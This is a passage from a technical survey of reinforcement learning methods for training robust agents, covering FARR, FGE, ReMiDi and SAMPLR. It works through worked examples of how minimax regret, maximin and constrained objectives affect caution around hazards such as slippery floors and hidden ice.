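The test does favour FARR, though, because it measures the lowest return over feasible goals, which FARR is designed to raise. A regret-based student is trained to limit its largest regret instead, so it might have scored lower even without any lava goals in training. Lanier and colleagues did not run regret-based training on platform goals alone, which would have separated the effect of the training objective from that of the lava goals.

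Another experiment replaced PSRO with continuous training of all the networks, as in the original PAIRED. Neither FARR nor PAIRED converged. The policies kept cycling, and the worst-case return on platform goals never rose above −9. Penalizing impossible levels correctly does not remove the training problems caused by several agents learning at once.

### Pushing simulated robots

The other tests used the HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D robots in the MuJoCo simulator. At every time step, a random horizontal force pushed the robot's torso. The adversary controlled two parameters that determined the pushes' typical strength and direction, and some settings made it virtually impossible to earn any reward.

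Lanier and colleagues tried three thresholds for each robot. For the evaluation, they divided the two parameters into a grid of 121 settings, trained seven policies to completion on each one, and counted the setting as feasible if the average return reached the threshold. They then measured each method's lowest average return over the feasible settings.

Worst-case training failed throughout because its adversary always chose pushes that no robot could withstand. FARR's adversary chose a mixture of settings, some well inside the feasible region and some at its edge. FARR generally gave the best worst-case results, but not always by a clear margin. With the highest threshold, regret-based training also did well on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and domain randomization did well on Hopper. A high threshold leaves fewer and easier settings in the test, so a method that ignores the threshold is less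 likely to do badly.

Each MuJoCo experiment took roughly 72 hours on a computer with 128 logical processor cores, even though the adversary had only two parameters. FARR also leaves most of what it learns about a level unused, since it trains a policy there only to get one number.

### One safe run proves that a level is solvable

Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE) gets its evidence from the student's own training episodes, so Yu and colleagues developed it for "avoid" tasks, in which the robot only has to stay out of unsafe states. Entering an unsafe state gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode; otherwise the return is 0.

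One example is a car following another. The level's parameters set how sharply the car can accelerate or brake, which depends on the weather, and how fast it is closing in at the start. On dry roads a good driver can always avoid a crash, but in a severe snowstorm at high speed nobody can. FGE looks for the largest set of levels on which the car can stay safe while training a policy for that set.

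In a deterministic simulator, a single safe episode proves that a level is solvable, since the same actions would work again. But a crash doesn't prove that the level is unsolvable, because a better policy might have avoided it. An ordinary classifier trained on both outcomes would label every level that the current policy fails as unsolvable.

FGE therefore trains its classifier on two sources of examples. A share α comes from the record of levels on which the robot has ever stayed safe, all labelled safe. The rest comes from recent episodes, labelled by their outcome. For a level θ in the record, the ideal classifier's output is

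q(θ) = [α d(θ) + (1 − α) s(θ) ρ(θ)] / [α d(θ) + (1 − α) ρ(θ)].

Here d(θ) is the level's frequency in the record, ρ(θ) is its frequency in recent episodes, and s(θ) is the current policy's chance of staying safe on it. In the experiments, α was 0.5 and a level counted as solvable if q was at least 0.5.

Suppose an earlier version of the policy got past a spill, but the current one always crashes there, so s = 0. If the spill is equally common in the record and in recent episodes, q is 0.5 and the level still counts as solvable. A classifier trained only on recent episodes would output 0. If the spill is three times as common in recent episodes as in the record, q falls to 0.25. The level would then count as solvable only if the policy stayed safe in at least a third of its attempts.

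On an unsolvable level, every example is a crash, so the ideal output is 0. A neural network can still make mistakes, particularly near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable levels.

### Exploring and rehearsing

FGE uses the classifier to decide where the student trains. Its levels come from three sources:

- **Explore (88 percent):** random levels that the classifier does not yet count as solvable.
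- **Rehearsal (10 percent):** levels that the robot has solved before but on which the current policy seems likely to fail.
- **Base (2 percent):** random levels of any kind.

A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to stay safe on each solved level. In each round, the program adds the level with the lowest predicted chance of staying safe to a rehearsal buffer. Because a past run on this level was safe, its best return is known to be 0, so a crash there means a regret of exactly 1. FGE can therefore measure regret on solved levels without an antagonist or a separately trained policy.

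Unlike a regret-based filter, FGE deliberately trains on unsolved levels (the explore levels), which include all the impossible ones. As the robot solves more of the solvable levels, the impossible ones must make up a growing share of those left. This wastes some training, but FGE has no other way to find hard levels that are solvable. Meanwhile, the rehearsal buffer keeps the robot from forgetting levels it has already solved.

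This scheme comes from online learning, where a similar procedure provably converges. The proof requires an objective with a simple shape and an exact search for the worst level. Neural network training meets neither requirement, so FGE has no such guarantee.

### How FGE compared with the other methods

The main comparison covered five tasks. In the simplest, 90 percent of random starting positions were easy, 9.99 percent were impossible and only 0.01 percent were hard but solvable. The other four involved a car on a circular track with two more cars, a hopper above two floating platforms, a cheetah-like robot that had to keep its head within a height range, and an aircraft following another in formation.

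FGE had the highest safety rate overall, and its coverage of hard levels was over 50 percent higher than that of the best earlier method. A level counted as hard if domain randomization failed on it in every training run and at least one other method succeeded. On the harder tasks, the other methods fell short of FGE by 40 to 90 percent. The error bars came from only three training runs.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* gives a different reason for each environment design method's weaker results:

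| Method | What goes wrong on a hard but solvable level |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | Both agents crash, so the estimated regret is 0 |
| FARR | The fresh policy may fail too, so the level wrongly counts as infeasible |
| SFL | The success rate is 0, so learnability is 0 |
| ACCEL | PVL often favours levels that the robot has already solved |

FARR is likely to make this error when a level requires skills that a robot would normally learn on easier levels. The fresh policy starts untrained, and in this comparison it had only 50,000 training steps.

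ACCEL also had a disadvantage unrelated to how it chooses levels: it made far fewer policy updates over the same total number of steps. The standard setup updated the policy after every 30 time steps in each of 1,024 parallel simulations. The ACCEL implementation updated it only after a full-length episode, which lasted 1,000 steps on most of the tasks. Its poor results here are therefore weak evidence against editing levels.

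On the hopper task, the difficult levels start the robot over a small gap between the platforms, where it needs a recovery manoeuvre to avoid falling through. These levels can be solved, but the original form of level replay (PLR) did not concentrate on them, although it favoured some regions over others. FGE first learned to stay safe on the flat parts, stopped exploring there, and eventually took a third of its samples from the gap, which it solved by the end of training.

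On the car track, the rarest hard case was overtaking through a tight space. FGE practised this far more often than VDS, a method that picks levels on which several value networks disagree. FGE's car stayed safe, while the VDS car crashed. Removing the explore levels on this task significantly reduced coverage of hard levels. Removing rehearsal reduced that coverage less, but the policy lost more of the easy levels.

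FGE also led on two versions of a lunar lander that receives only camera-like images and a fuel reading. One version had nine adjustable parameters. In these tests, the researchers compared FGE only with domain randomization, VDS and PLR, so they did not test the other environment design methods with images.

These safety rates count only the levels that at least one method solved in at least one run. They exclude any solvable levels that no method solved, so FGE's coverage of nearly 100 percent doesn't mean that it solved nearly every solvable level. On every task except the simplest, FGE solved almost all of the levels that only one method solved.

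### When chance plays a part

FGE depends on deterministic dynamics, because otherwise one safe run is weak evidence that a level is solvable. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps in front of the robot half the time, too late for any policy to react. The robot eventually gets through safely, and FGE records the level as solvable. The robot then keeps crashing in half its attempts, so the level looks like one it has forgotten how to solve, and the program may keep rehearsing it even though the true regret is zero.

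SFL has the same problem with randomness, as the randomly opening door showed. In principle, FARR handles this better because its threshold applies to an average return. If λ were set to require a 90 percent chance of safety, FARR would classify the pedestrian level as infeasible, provided it ran enough episodes to estimate the average. Yu and colleagues suggest giving FGE a similar limit on the probability of failure, but say this would be harder to add to FGE than to domain randomization.

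## Does minimising regret make a robot cautious?

Minimising regret makes a robot cautious only if the reward penalises harm heavily enough. A robust policy does nearly as well as possible on every level, whereas a cautious policy accepts a lower return to make harm less likely or less severe. The lost return adds to the policy's regret. When the robot can't tell whether a hazard is present, the minimax regret policy may take the risk some of the time.

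### A hazard the robot can see

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a puddle. Going around it takes longer and earns 8 points. Driving through earns 10, but on one trip in twenty the robot skids into someone and loses H points. Driving through therefore has an expected return of 10 − 0.05H, and going around is better only if H is above 40.

If H is 20, driving through averages 9, so a robot that goes around has a regret of 1. A regret-based teacher would treat the detour as a weakness and train the robot to drive through. If H is 100, driving through averages only 5, and the same teacher would train the robot to go around.

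A different decision rule would not change this. If the robot can recognise every level, one policy can take the best option on each. That policy has the highest average return, the highest minimum return and zero regret, so it is optimal under all three rules. Regret-based training may give the robot more practice with puddles, but the penalty H determines how it learns to handle them.

### A floor that may be slippery

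Now suppose the floor is either dry or slippery and the robot can't tell which. Crossing earns 10 on a dry floor and loses L on a slippery one. Stopping earns 0 on both.

| Choice | Return if dry | Return if slippery | Regret if dry | Regret if slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −L | 0 | L |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each action is better in a different state, and the robot doesn't know which state it is in. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that nobody can maximise the outcome in such a case, so the most anyone can do is look for a reasonable way to choose.

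Maximin stops however small L is, even if the worst outcome is a scuffed parcel, because the lowest return is −L from crossing and 0 from stopping. Minimax regret over fixed choices picks the choice with the smaller maximum regret. The maximum is L for crossing and 10 for stopping, so it crosses if L is below 10.

A policy can also randomise. If the robot crosses with probability p, its expected return is 10p on a dry floor and −Lp on a slippery one. Its regrets are therefore 10(1 − p) and Lp. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

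10(1 − p) = Lp, so p = 10/(10 + L).

| Cost of crossing a slippery floor (L) | Probability of crossing | Largest regret when randomising | Largest regret with a fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 990 | 1% | 9.9 | 10 |

At equilibrium, the teacher makes the floor slippery in the same share of episodes, 10/(10 + L). When L is 90, that is one episode in ten, and crossing averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as stopping, so the student cannot raise its average return by changing its behaviour. The teacher's share of slippery episodes depends on L, not on how often real floors are slippery.

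### Is one crossing in ten acceptable?

With L at 90, the robot would cross about 100 of every 1,000 slippery floors. That might be tolerable if the harm were a broken parcel, but few hospitals would accept it if the harm were an injured patient.

Randomising also reduces regret less when the harm is greater. When L is 10, it halves the largest regret, from 10 to 5. When L is 90, it lowers the largest regret only from 10 to 9, so requiring the robot always to stop makes the largest regret only 1 higher than randomising does. Raising L makes crossing rarer but never rules it out. The developer would have to set L at 9,990 to reduce the probability of crossing to one in a thousand.

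Economists face the same problem when a planner chooses between two treatments for a population. *Econometrics For Decision Making* describes a minimax regret planner who gives one treatment to a fraction of the patients and the other to the rest. If the planner must treat everyone alike, they pick the treatment that would have gone to at least half of the patients. Likewise, a robot that must make a fixed choice crosses when p is above one half. Laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often forbid splitting a population, and a robot that exposes some people to a risk at random is open to a similar objection.

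Randomisation also occurs beyond this small example. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which even unlimited data might not reveal the better treatment. In a large class of these problems, every minimax regret rule randomises for at least some data, while maximin often selects a rule that ignores the data. The paper also derives a minimax regret rule that randomises less than the other known ones, which might suit a developer who wants to limit randomisation.

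A robot with more options may need to gamble less. Suppose it can also creep across, earning 6 if the floor is dry and losing 1 if it is slippery. Creeping then has a regret of 4 on a dry floor and 1 on a slippery one. With L at 90, a robot that must make a fixed choice creeps under minimax regret but still stops under maximin. A robot that can randomise under minimax regret creeps about 97 percent of the time and crosses at full speed the other 3 percent. Minimising regret produces something like ordinary care here, but only because the simulator includes a careful way to cross.

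### A racing car on invisible ice

A driving experiment shows that regret-based training can also give a robot too little practice with a hidden hazard. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) added ice to a car racing game. The driver couldn't see the ice and couldn't brake or accelerate on it. Under the conditions the driver was meant for, ice covered about 6 percent of the track on average.

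Robust PLR exposed the driver to less ice than domain randomization did. The researchers had worried that a teacher that favoured icy roads would produce a driver that drove very slowly in fair weather. They suggest that the teacher favoured dry tracks instead because these allow higher returns and therefore larger regrets.

On test tracks with 40 percent ice, robust PLR averaged 43 points and domain randomization 95, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. SAMPLR, a version of robust PLR that corrects the training data for the true odds of ice, averaged 195. It also scored 616 points under the usual conditions, compared with 543 for robust PLR, so its better handling of ice did not come from driving too slowly everywhere.

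### A robot that never looks for the bowl

Too much caution can make a robot useless. Lanier and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot can't see which cabinet holds the bowl, and it receives a penalty if it tries to fetch the bowl and fails.

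If a worst-case teacher can put the bowl in the locked cabinet, the robot never tries to fetch it in any Nash equilibrium. But the designers expect the bowl to always be in one of the other two cabinets, so the robot should always try. Their method, FARR, excludes levels where no policy can reach a set return. It penalises the teacher 500 points for using the locked cabinet. The teacher then uses the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to try every time.

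Minimax regret can also make the robot try. Suppose that fetching the bowl earns a reward of 10 from the left cabinet and 5 from the middle one, a failed attempt earns −2, and not trying earns 0. The largest regret is 2 for trying and 10 for not trying, so a robot that must make a fixed choice tries. If it can randomise, it tries with probability 5/6.

The slippery floor corresponds to the locked cabinet, but real floors do get wet, so removing it from training would be a mistake. The best possible return on a slippery floor is 0, which the robot gets by stopping. If the designer sets FARR's threshold at 1, as in the cabinet game, FARR treats the slippery floor as infeasible and drops it from training, and the robot learns to cross every floor. Lowering the threshold to 0 is a small change, but it keeps the slippery floor in training, and the robot then always stops.

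### When injuries and unfinished tasks both count as failure

PAIRED's Theorem 1 guarantees success wherever it was possible, but only if the gap in payoff between successes and failures is wider than the spread within either group. The designer must also decide what counts as failure, so the theorem alone doesn't show that minimising regret makes a robot cautious.

Suppose the reward is 10 for a delivery, 0 for an unfinished task and −L for an injury, and only a delivery counts as success. The gap between success and the best failure is 10, and the failures are spread over L points, so the theorem applies only if L is below 10. It then guarantees that the robot crosses the possibly slippery floor. Crossing succeeds when the floor is dry, and no policy can deliver the parcel when it is slippery, so injuring someone there does not break the guarantee. With a higher reward for delivery, the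 theorem also applies to worse injuries. For example, the robot still crosses if the reward is −90 for an injury and 100 for a delivery.

The designer could instead count any outcome without an injury as success. The gap is then L and successful outcomes differ by up to 10 points, so the theorem applies if L is above 10. The theorem then guarantees that the robot avoids injuring anyone on the slippery floor, but not that it ever delivers anything.

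Dennis and colleagues criticise maximin using an example with the same structure as the slippery floor. In their example, success earns a reward of 100 and the bad case loses only 1. If the loss were 150, minimax regret would also choose the policy that does nothing useful on either level.

Harm usually comes in more than one grade. Suppose a delivery earns 10, stopping 0, a near miss −5, a minor injury −30 and a serious injury −90. The designer can draw the line between success and failure in four places:

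| Outcomes that count as success | Gap | Spread of successes | Spread of failures | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 0 | 90 | No |
| Delivery or stopping | 5 | 10 | 85 | No |
| Delivery, stopping or near miss | 25 | 15 | 60 | No |
| Everything except serious injury | 60 | 40 | 0 | Yes |

The theorem applies only if minor injuries count as successes. In that case, it rules out serious injuries that the robot could have avoided, but not minor ones.

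### Why stopping needs its own reward

Some levels have no good outcome, and the most a robot can do in them is stop safely or limit the damage. It won't learn to do this if every failure earns the same reward. Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), for example, gives −1 for any crash. In the snowstorm example from *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, a car that brakes and hits the vehicle in front at walking pace therefore earns no more than one that hits it at full speed.

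Training has nothing to reinforce on such a level, and a teacher with exact regret would not choose it anyway.

A separate reward for stopping changes this. In the sealed corridor from the first example, waiting until the episode ended scored −5 and ramming the door scored −9. Suppose the robot can now stop and call for help for a score of −1. That becomes the best achievable return, so waiting has a regret of 4 and ramming a regret of 8. This regret gives the teacher an incentive to choose the corridor until the robot learns to call for help.

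The reward for stopping also affects what the robot does when it is unsure. If stopping on the possibly slippery floor earns s instead of 0, the probability of crossing becomes

p = (10 − s)/(10 + L).

When L is 90 and s is 5, the robot crosses one time in twenty instead of one in ten. When s is 10, it never crosses, even if nearly all floors are dry.

In Lava World, jumping into the lava ended a hopeless search with the smallest penalty, which may explain why agents from worst-case training did it. An action that ended the search with an even smaller penalty would have given them a harmless way out.

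### Limits on harm and tail risk

Two other approaches aim at caution more directly. One sets a limit on how often harm may occur. The other maximises CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes. The table compares these with the earlier rules on the possibly slippery floor, with L at 90 and stopping worth 0:

| Training objective | If 5% of floors are slippery | If 0.1% of floors are slippery |
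|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | Always crosses | Always crosses |
| Maximin | Never crosses | Never crosses |
| Minimax regret with randomising | Crosses 10% of the time | Crosses 10% of the time |
| Harm on at most 1 trip in 1,000 | Crosses 2% of the time | Always crosses |
| Highest average over the worst 10% of trips | Never crosses | Always crosses |

In the last row, when 5 percent of floors are slippery, half of the worst tenth of trips end in a slip. Those trips average (10 − 90)/2 = −40, so stopping is better. When only 0.1 percent of floors are slippery, slips make up 1 percent of the worst tenth, which averages 9. Maximin and minimax regret each give the same answer in both columns because they ignore the odds. This is an advantage when the odds are unknown, but it wastes information when they are known.

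Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, write the limit on harm as a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ 1(sₜ ∈ D)] ≤ κ.

D is the set of unsafe states, and the second sum counts how often the robot enters one. Since an unsafe state ends the episode, κ is the highest acceptable chance of harm per episode. The developer no longer has to decide how many deliveries an injury is worth. But the limit applies to the average over all episodes, so a robot can meet it while entering an unsafe state every time on a rare kind of level. This is why the robot in the table always crosses when slippery floors are rare enough.

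Turchetta and colleagues also use a teacher, but to keep the student safe during training. When the student enters a dangerous state, the teacher returns it to a safe one. A constraint limits how often the student can rely on this help, so that it learns to manage alone. This protection matters most when training on a physical robot, because a crash in a simulator causes no physical harm.

A constraint on harm can work alongside a teacher that looks for hard levels. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* tests this on its simplest task, in which an agent steers left or right around obstacles as it falls. The agent had to use as little control effort as possible while staying safe. The researchers combined two safe reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and SauteRL, with FGE's choice of levels and, separately, with domain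 randomization.

With both algorithms, FGE gave much better combinations of reward and safe coverage than domain randomization. The constrained agents also earned more reward than agents trained only to stay safe. However, this was a toy task, and even with a constraint, the researchers still had to weigh harm against reward by trying a range of penalty settings for each algorithm.

Risk aversion can also improve performance on the task itself. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) compares plans made with and without risk aversion, using the same learned model of how a simulated car moves. The risk-averse car slowed down, took a wider turn and completed it, while the car without risk aversion clipped the corner.

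### Learning caution in unfamiliar situations

All these objectives assume that training includes the hazard, or at least that the reward covers it. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, wanted an agent to become cautious in situations for which it had never received any reward. Their method has four steps:

1. It trains many neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations. The networks start from different random settings, so they tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on new ones.
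2. It takes N of these networks and calculates the return that the current policy would get in the new situation according to each.
3. It keeps the k networks that predict the lowest returns.
4. It adjusts the policy to do better under those k predictions, then repeats from step 2 with other networks.

With k = N, the method optimises for the average prediction. With k = 1 and a large N, it approaches worst-case training. In between, it approximates CVaR over the worst k/N of the predictions. The update in step 4 uses counterfactual regret minimisation, but no teacher chooses scenarios, and the regret compares the agent's actions with better ones under the sampled rewards rather than comparing training levels.

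In the first test, the agent learned to label handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0, while an eleventh action, asking for help, always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing and letters, which it had never seen. With k = 1 and N = 20, and a separate policy for each picture, it asked for help with 89 percent of the clothing and 68 percent of the letters. Agents that relied on a single network asked for help with about 2 and 1 percent. The cautious agent still labelled nearly all new digits correctly and asked for help with 2 percent of them.

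The agent had to learn that asking for help was safe. All the networks had learned that this action always earned 0.25, but their predictions for the other actions differed on unfamiliar pictures, so asking for help had the best return under the pessimistic predictions. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 percent of the digits, making the agent more pessimistic no longer made it cautious, because the networks had too few examples to learn that the reward for help was constant. A robot would probably also need plenty of practice with a stop action in familiar conditions.

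The agent asked for help much less often when one policy had to cover all the new pictures together. With the same setting, it asked for help with 29 percent of the clothing pictures and 6 percent of the letters. In this case, the predictions in step 3 were the lowest on average over thousands of pictures, but not necessarily the lowest for each picture.

The last test was a simple driving game on a grid. The car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost 2 for each ditch space it drove over. If it hit an obstacle, it lost points equal to twice its speed. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. Agents without the pessimistic step almost always drove at full speed. More pessimistic agents drove more slowly, and their collisions were fewer and at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised the penalty for hitting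 obstacles in the ditch to those on the road, and the pessimistic agents acted on those networks' predictions.

The method assumes that the effects of the agent's actions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce their problem with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time, but snow also changes how the car moves, and their method does not handle uncertainty about movement. The slippery floor presents the same difficulty. The method also stores a separate entry for every state and recalculates exact returns in each round, so it would need approximations to work on a robot with cameras and continuous movement.

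## What happens when the robot cannot see the hazard in time?

If a robot can't detect a hazard before it has to act, some of its regret will remain however long it trains. A teacher that maximises regret may keep choosing levels with this hazard and neglect others where the robot could still improve. The robot may also misjudge how likely the hazard is. For example, if hidden ice is much more common in training than on real roads, the robot may treat every shiny patch as ice. The ReMiDi algorithm addresses the first problem and SAMPLR addresses the second, but neither lets the robot see the hazard in time.

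### Regret that training cannot remove

Regret measures how far the robot falls short of the best policy for each level. That policy crosses if the floor is dry and stops if it is slippery. A robot that can't tell the floors apart can't match the best policy on both, and the regret that remains is called irreducible.

In the slippery-floor example, where crossing earns 10 on a dry floor and loses 90 on a slippery one, the minimax regret policy has a regret of 9 on each floor. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a level mastered once the student's regret on it is zero. By that standard, a robot that cannot see the hazard in time could not master both floors.

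*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why irreducible regret would remain even if the robot were compared only with policies that have the same sensors, which might seem a fairer comparison. The best policy for a single level can act as if it is always on that level. On a dry floor, for example, nothing beats a policy that always crosses, and that policy needs no sensors.

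Not every hidden fact causes this problem. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that irreducible regret is zero exactly when one action is best in every state the robot can't rule out. If creeping across were the best choice on both floors, the robot wouldn't need to know which one it was on. For two actions, they also give an exact formula:

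D = ½ ( E|δ| − |E δ| )

Here δ is the difference in cost between the two actions in the true state, and E is the average over the states that are still possible. On the slippery floor, the size of δ is 10 if the floor is dry and 90 if it is slippery, with opposite signs. The result depends on how common slippery floors are:

| Share of slippery floors | E\|δ\| | \|E δ\| | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
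| 5% | 14 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 5 |

The regret peaks at 10 percent, which is also the share that a regret-based teacher chooses at equilibrium. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, gives the general result that a minimax regret policy is also the best response to the worst-case odds. The teacher therefore chooses the mix of floors that leaves the robot with the most unavoidable regret.

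### Why training stagnates

Suppose the simulator also contains the corridor with a visible spill, where the robot's regret is 6. The robot could learn to steer around the spill and remove most of that regret. But its regret on the two floors is 9, so the teacher keeps choosing them, although the robot has nothing left to learn there.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this regret stagnation. It can happen even when the teacher's regret scores are exact, so it is a different problem from errors in those scores. Under the minimax regret rule, a robot that avoids the spill is also rated the same as one that doesn't, as long as both have a largest regret of 9.

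*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calculates how much this weakens the guarantee. On any real mix of levels, an exact minimax regret policy's average return falls short of the best possible by at most

g = (smallest possible maximum regret) − (irreducible regret of the real mix).

If 5 percent of real floors are slippery, g is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. The best policy for that mix always crosses and averages 5, while the minimax regret policy averages 0.5, so the shortfall is 4.5, the most the bound allows. In the corridor with the visible spill, irreducible regret is zero and g is 9. The best return there is 8, so even a robot that never delivers anything would satisfy the guarantee.

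An entropy bonus for the teacher would help somewhat. With a regret of 9 on each of the two floors and 6 on the spill, the formula from Monette and colleagues with α = 2 gives the spill about 10 percent of the training and the floors the rest.

Monette and colleagues cite stagnation as one reason to score levels by learnability instead. But if the robot has to guess which way to turn for a goal it can't see, learnability can also stay at its maximum, as it does at the randomly opening door.

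### Refining the minimax regret rule

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes a stricter rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It solves a series of games between student and teacher:

1. The student and the teacher reach an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game.
2. The levels that the teacher used are set aside. In any history of observations and actions that can occur on them, the student must keep its current behaviour.
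3. The teacher chooses from the remaining levels, and the student minimises its largest regret there by changing its behaviour in other histories.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the first game settles what the robot does on the two floors. The second game uses only the remaining levels, such as the spill, so the robot finally learns to steer around it. The researchers prove that the final policy is still a minimax regret policy, because each game leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and the largest regret on the remaining levels can only fall or stay the same.

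The fixed behaviour can still restrict what the robot does in other corridors. If another corridor looks the same as the uncertain floor until a warning sign comes into view, the robot must follow its old policy up to that point.

Minimising regret afresh after every observation is a simpler rule, but the researchers show that it can increase regret. In their example, an agent bets $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. Following the signal wins $98 on average, for a regret of 2 on either level. An agent that minimises regret afresh after the signal ignores the odds and considers only that both levels are still possible, so it bets evenly on each and has a regret of 100.

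### How ReMiDi works

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is an approximate version of this procedure. The researchers built it on robust PLR, the method that replays high-regret levels:

1. The program runs robust PLR with one buffer for a fixed number of iterations, such as 1,000, and assumes that training is then close to equilibrium.
2. It keeps that buffer as a record and starts an empty one.
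3. For each new level, it repeats the student's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations.
4. If the whole episode matches one on an earlier level, it rejects the new level. Otherwise, the level can enter the new buffer if its regret is high enough.
5. The student updates its policy only from the parts of an episode that differ from the earlier levels.
6. After the same number of iterations, the program starts another buffer, up to a set limit.

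The theory requires a separate policy at each stage, but the practical version trains one network throughout. Training on new levels could therefore change the student's behaviour on old ones.

### Mazes, levers and walking robots

The first test of ReMiDi used a game with six levels and one decision per level. When every level looked different, ordinary minimax regret training reached zero regret on all six. In a second version, each level looked identical to one other. With the game's rewards, the lowest achievable maximum regret was 1 on one of the three pairs and 0.175 on each of the other two. Ordinary training reached 1 on the first pair but stopped improving on the other two, while ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three.

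In the maze experiment, half of the random levels were T-mazes, where the goal is at one end of a fork and the agent can't see which. A correct guess gave a reward of 1 and a wrong one gave -1, so even the best guesser had a regret of 1. The reward in an ordinary maze was at most about 0.9, so its regret was always lower. Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi went on to train on ordinary mazes and solved more of the test mazes.

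A similar test blindfolded the agent on half of the random levels. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on the levels with irreducible regret. It still solved many ordinary mazes, though ReMiDi did better. Practice on levels with irreducible regret can evidently teach skills that are useful elsewhere.

The clearest failure came in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent received 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one on levels where the answer was visible, and 10 or −10 on levels where it was hidden. A random guess on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while the largest possible regret on a visible level is 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levels and never learned to pull the lever it was shown. ReMiDi always pulled the right lever on visible levels and did no worse than Robust PLR on hidden ones.

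The last test used four simulated robots in the Brax physics simulator. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its actions. On others, it had to guess an unseen correct action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives average walking returns without distortion, over 10 training runs:

| Training method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
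| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Worst-case training | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The researchers designed all these tests to produce irreducible regret. They report that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level and partly because the regret scores were inaccurate. More accurate scores could therefore make stagnation more common. The experiments also did not include a comparison with domain randomization. In the maze and lever tests, half of the random levels were ordinary, so domain randomization would have given the agent steady practice on them.

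### What ReMiDi costs

In theory, ReMiDi may need as many stages as there are levels. The experiments used four buffers in the mazes and two in the lever game and Brax, so the total amount of training stayed fixed.

The harder requirement is knowing whether an episode could also have occurred on an earlier level. In a deterministic simulator, the program can check this by replaying the actions. With a noisy camera, two episodes would almost never match exactly, so every level would seem new. The researchers suggest training a model to estimate how likely an episode is on the earlier levels, but they did not test this.

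ReMiDi also does not change how the robot behaves on the uncertain floor. The robot still crosses one slippery floor in ten, because the first stage sets that behaviour and later stages preserve it.

### Learning the wrong odds

The second problem concerns what the robot infers from an ambiguous observation. The teacher changes how common a hidden condition is during training, and the robot learns to act as if the condition were equally common in the real world. Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

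Suppose there is ice on 5 percent of real roads but on 50 percent of training levels. The road ahead shines. Icy roads shine 80 percent of the time, and ice-free roads, which may be wet, shine 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of ice on a real road that shines is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%.

In training, the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

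Now suppose that driving slowly always earns 5, and driving fast earns 10 without ice. The table shows the average return from driving fast on a road that shines, for two penalties for driving fast on ice:

| Roads with ice | Chance of ice if the road shines | Driving fast, penalty of 10 | Driving fast, penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| 5% (real roads) | 17% | 6.5 | −0.4 |
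| 50% | 80% | −6 | −38 |

On real roads, the robot should drive fast if the penalty is 10 and slowly if it is 50. If it was trained with ice on half the levels, it drives slowly in both cases, which is too cautious when the penalty is 10. With ice on 0.5 percent of levels, it drives fast in both cases, which is too bold when the penalty is 50.

With a perfect ice detector, the share of icy roads in training would not matter, as long as there were some, because the chance of ice given the detector's reading would always be 0 or 100 percent. The shift in that share causes harm only when the robot is still uncertain and its best action depends on whether the road is icy.

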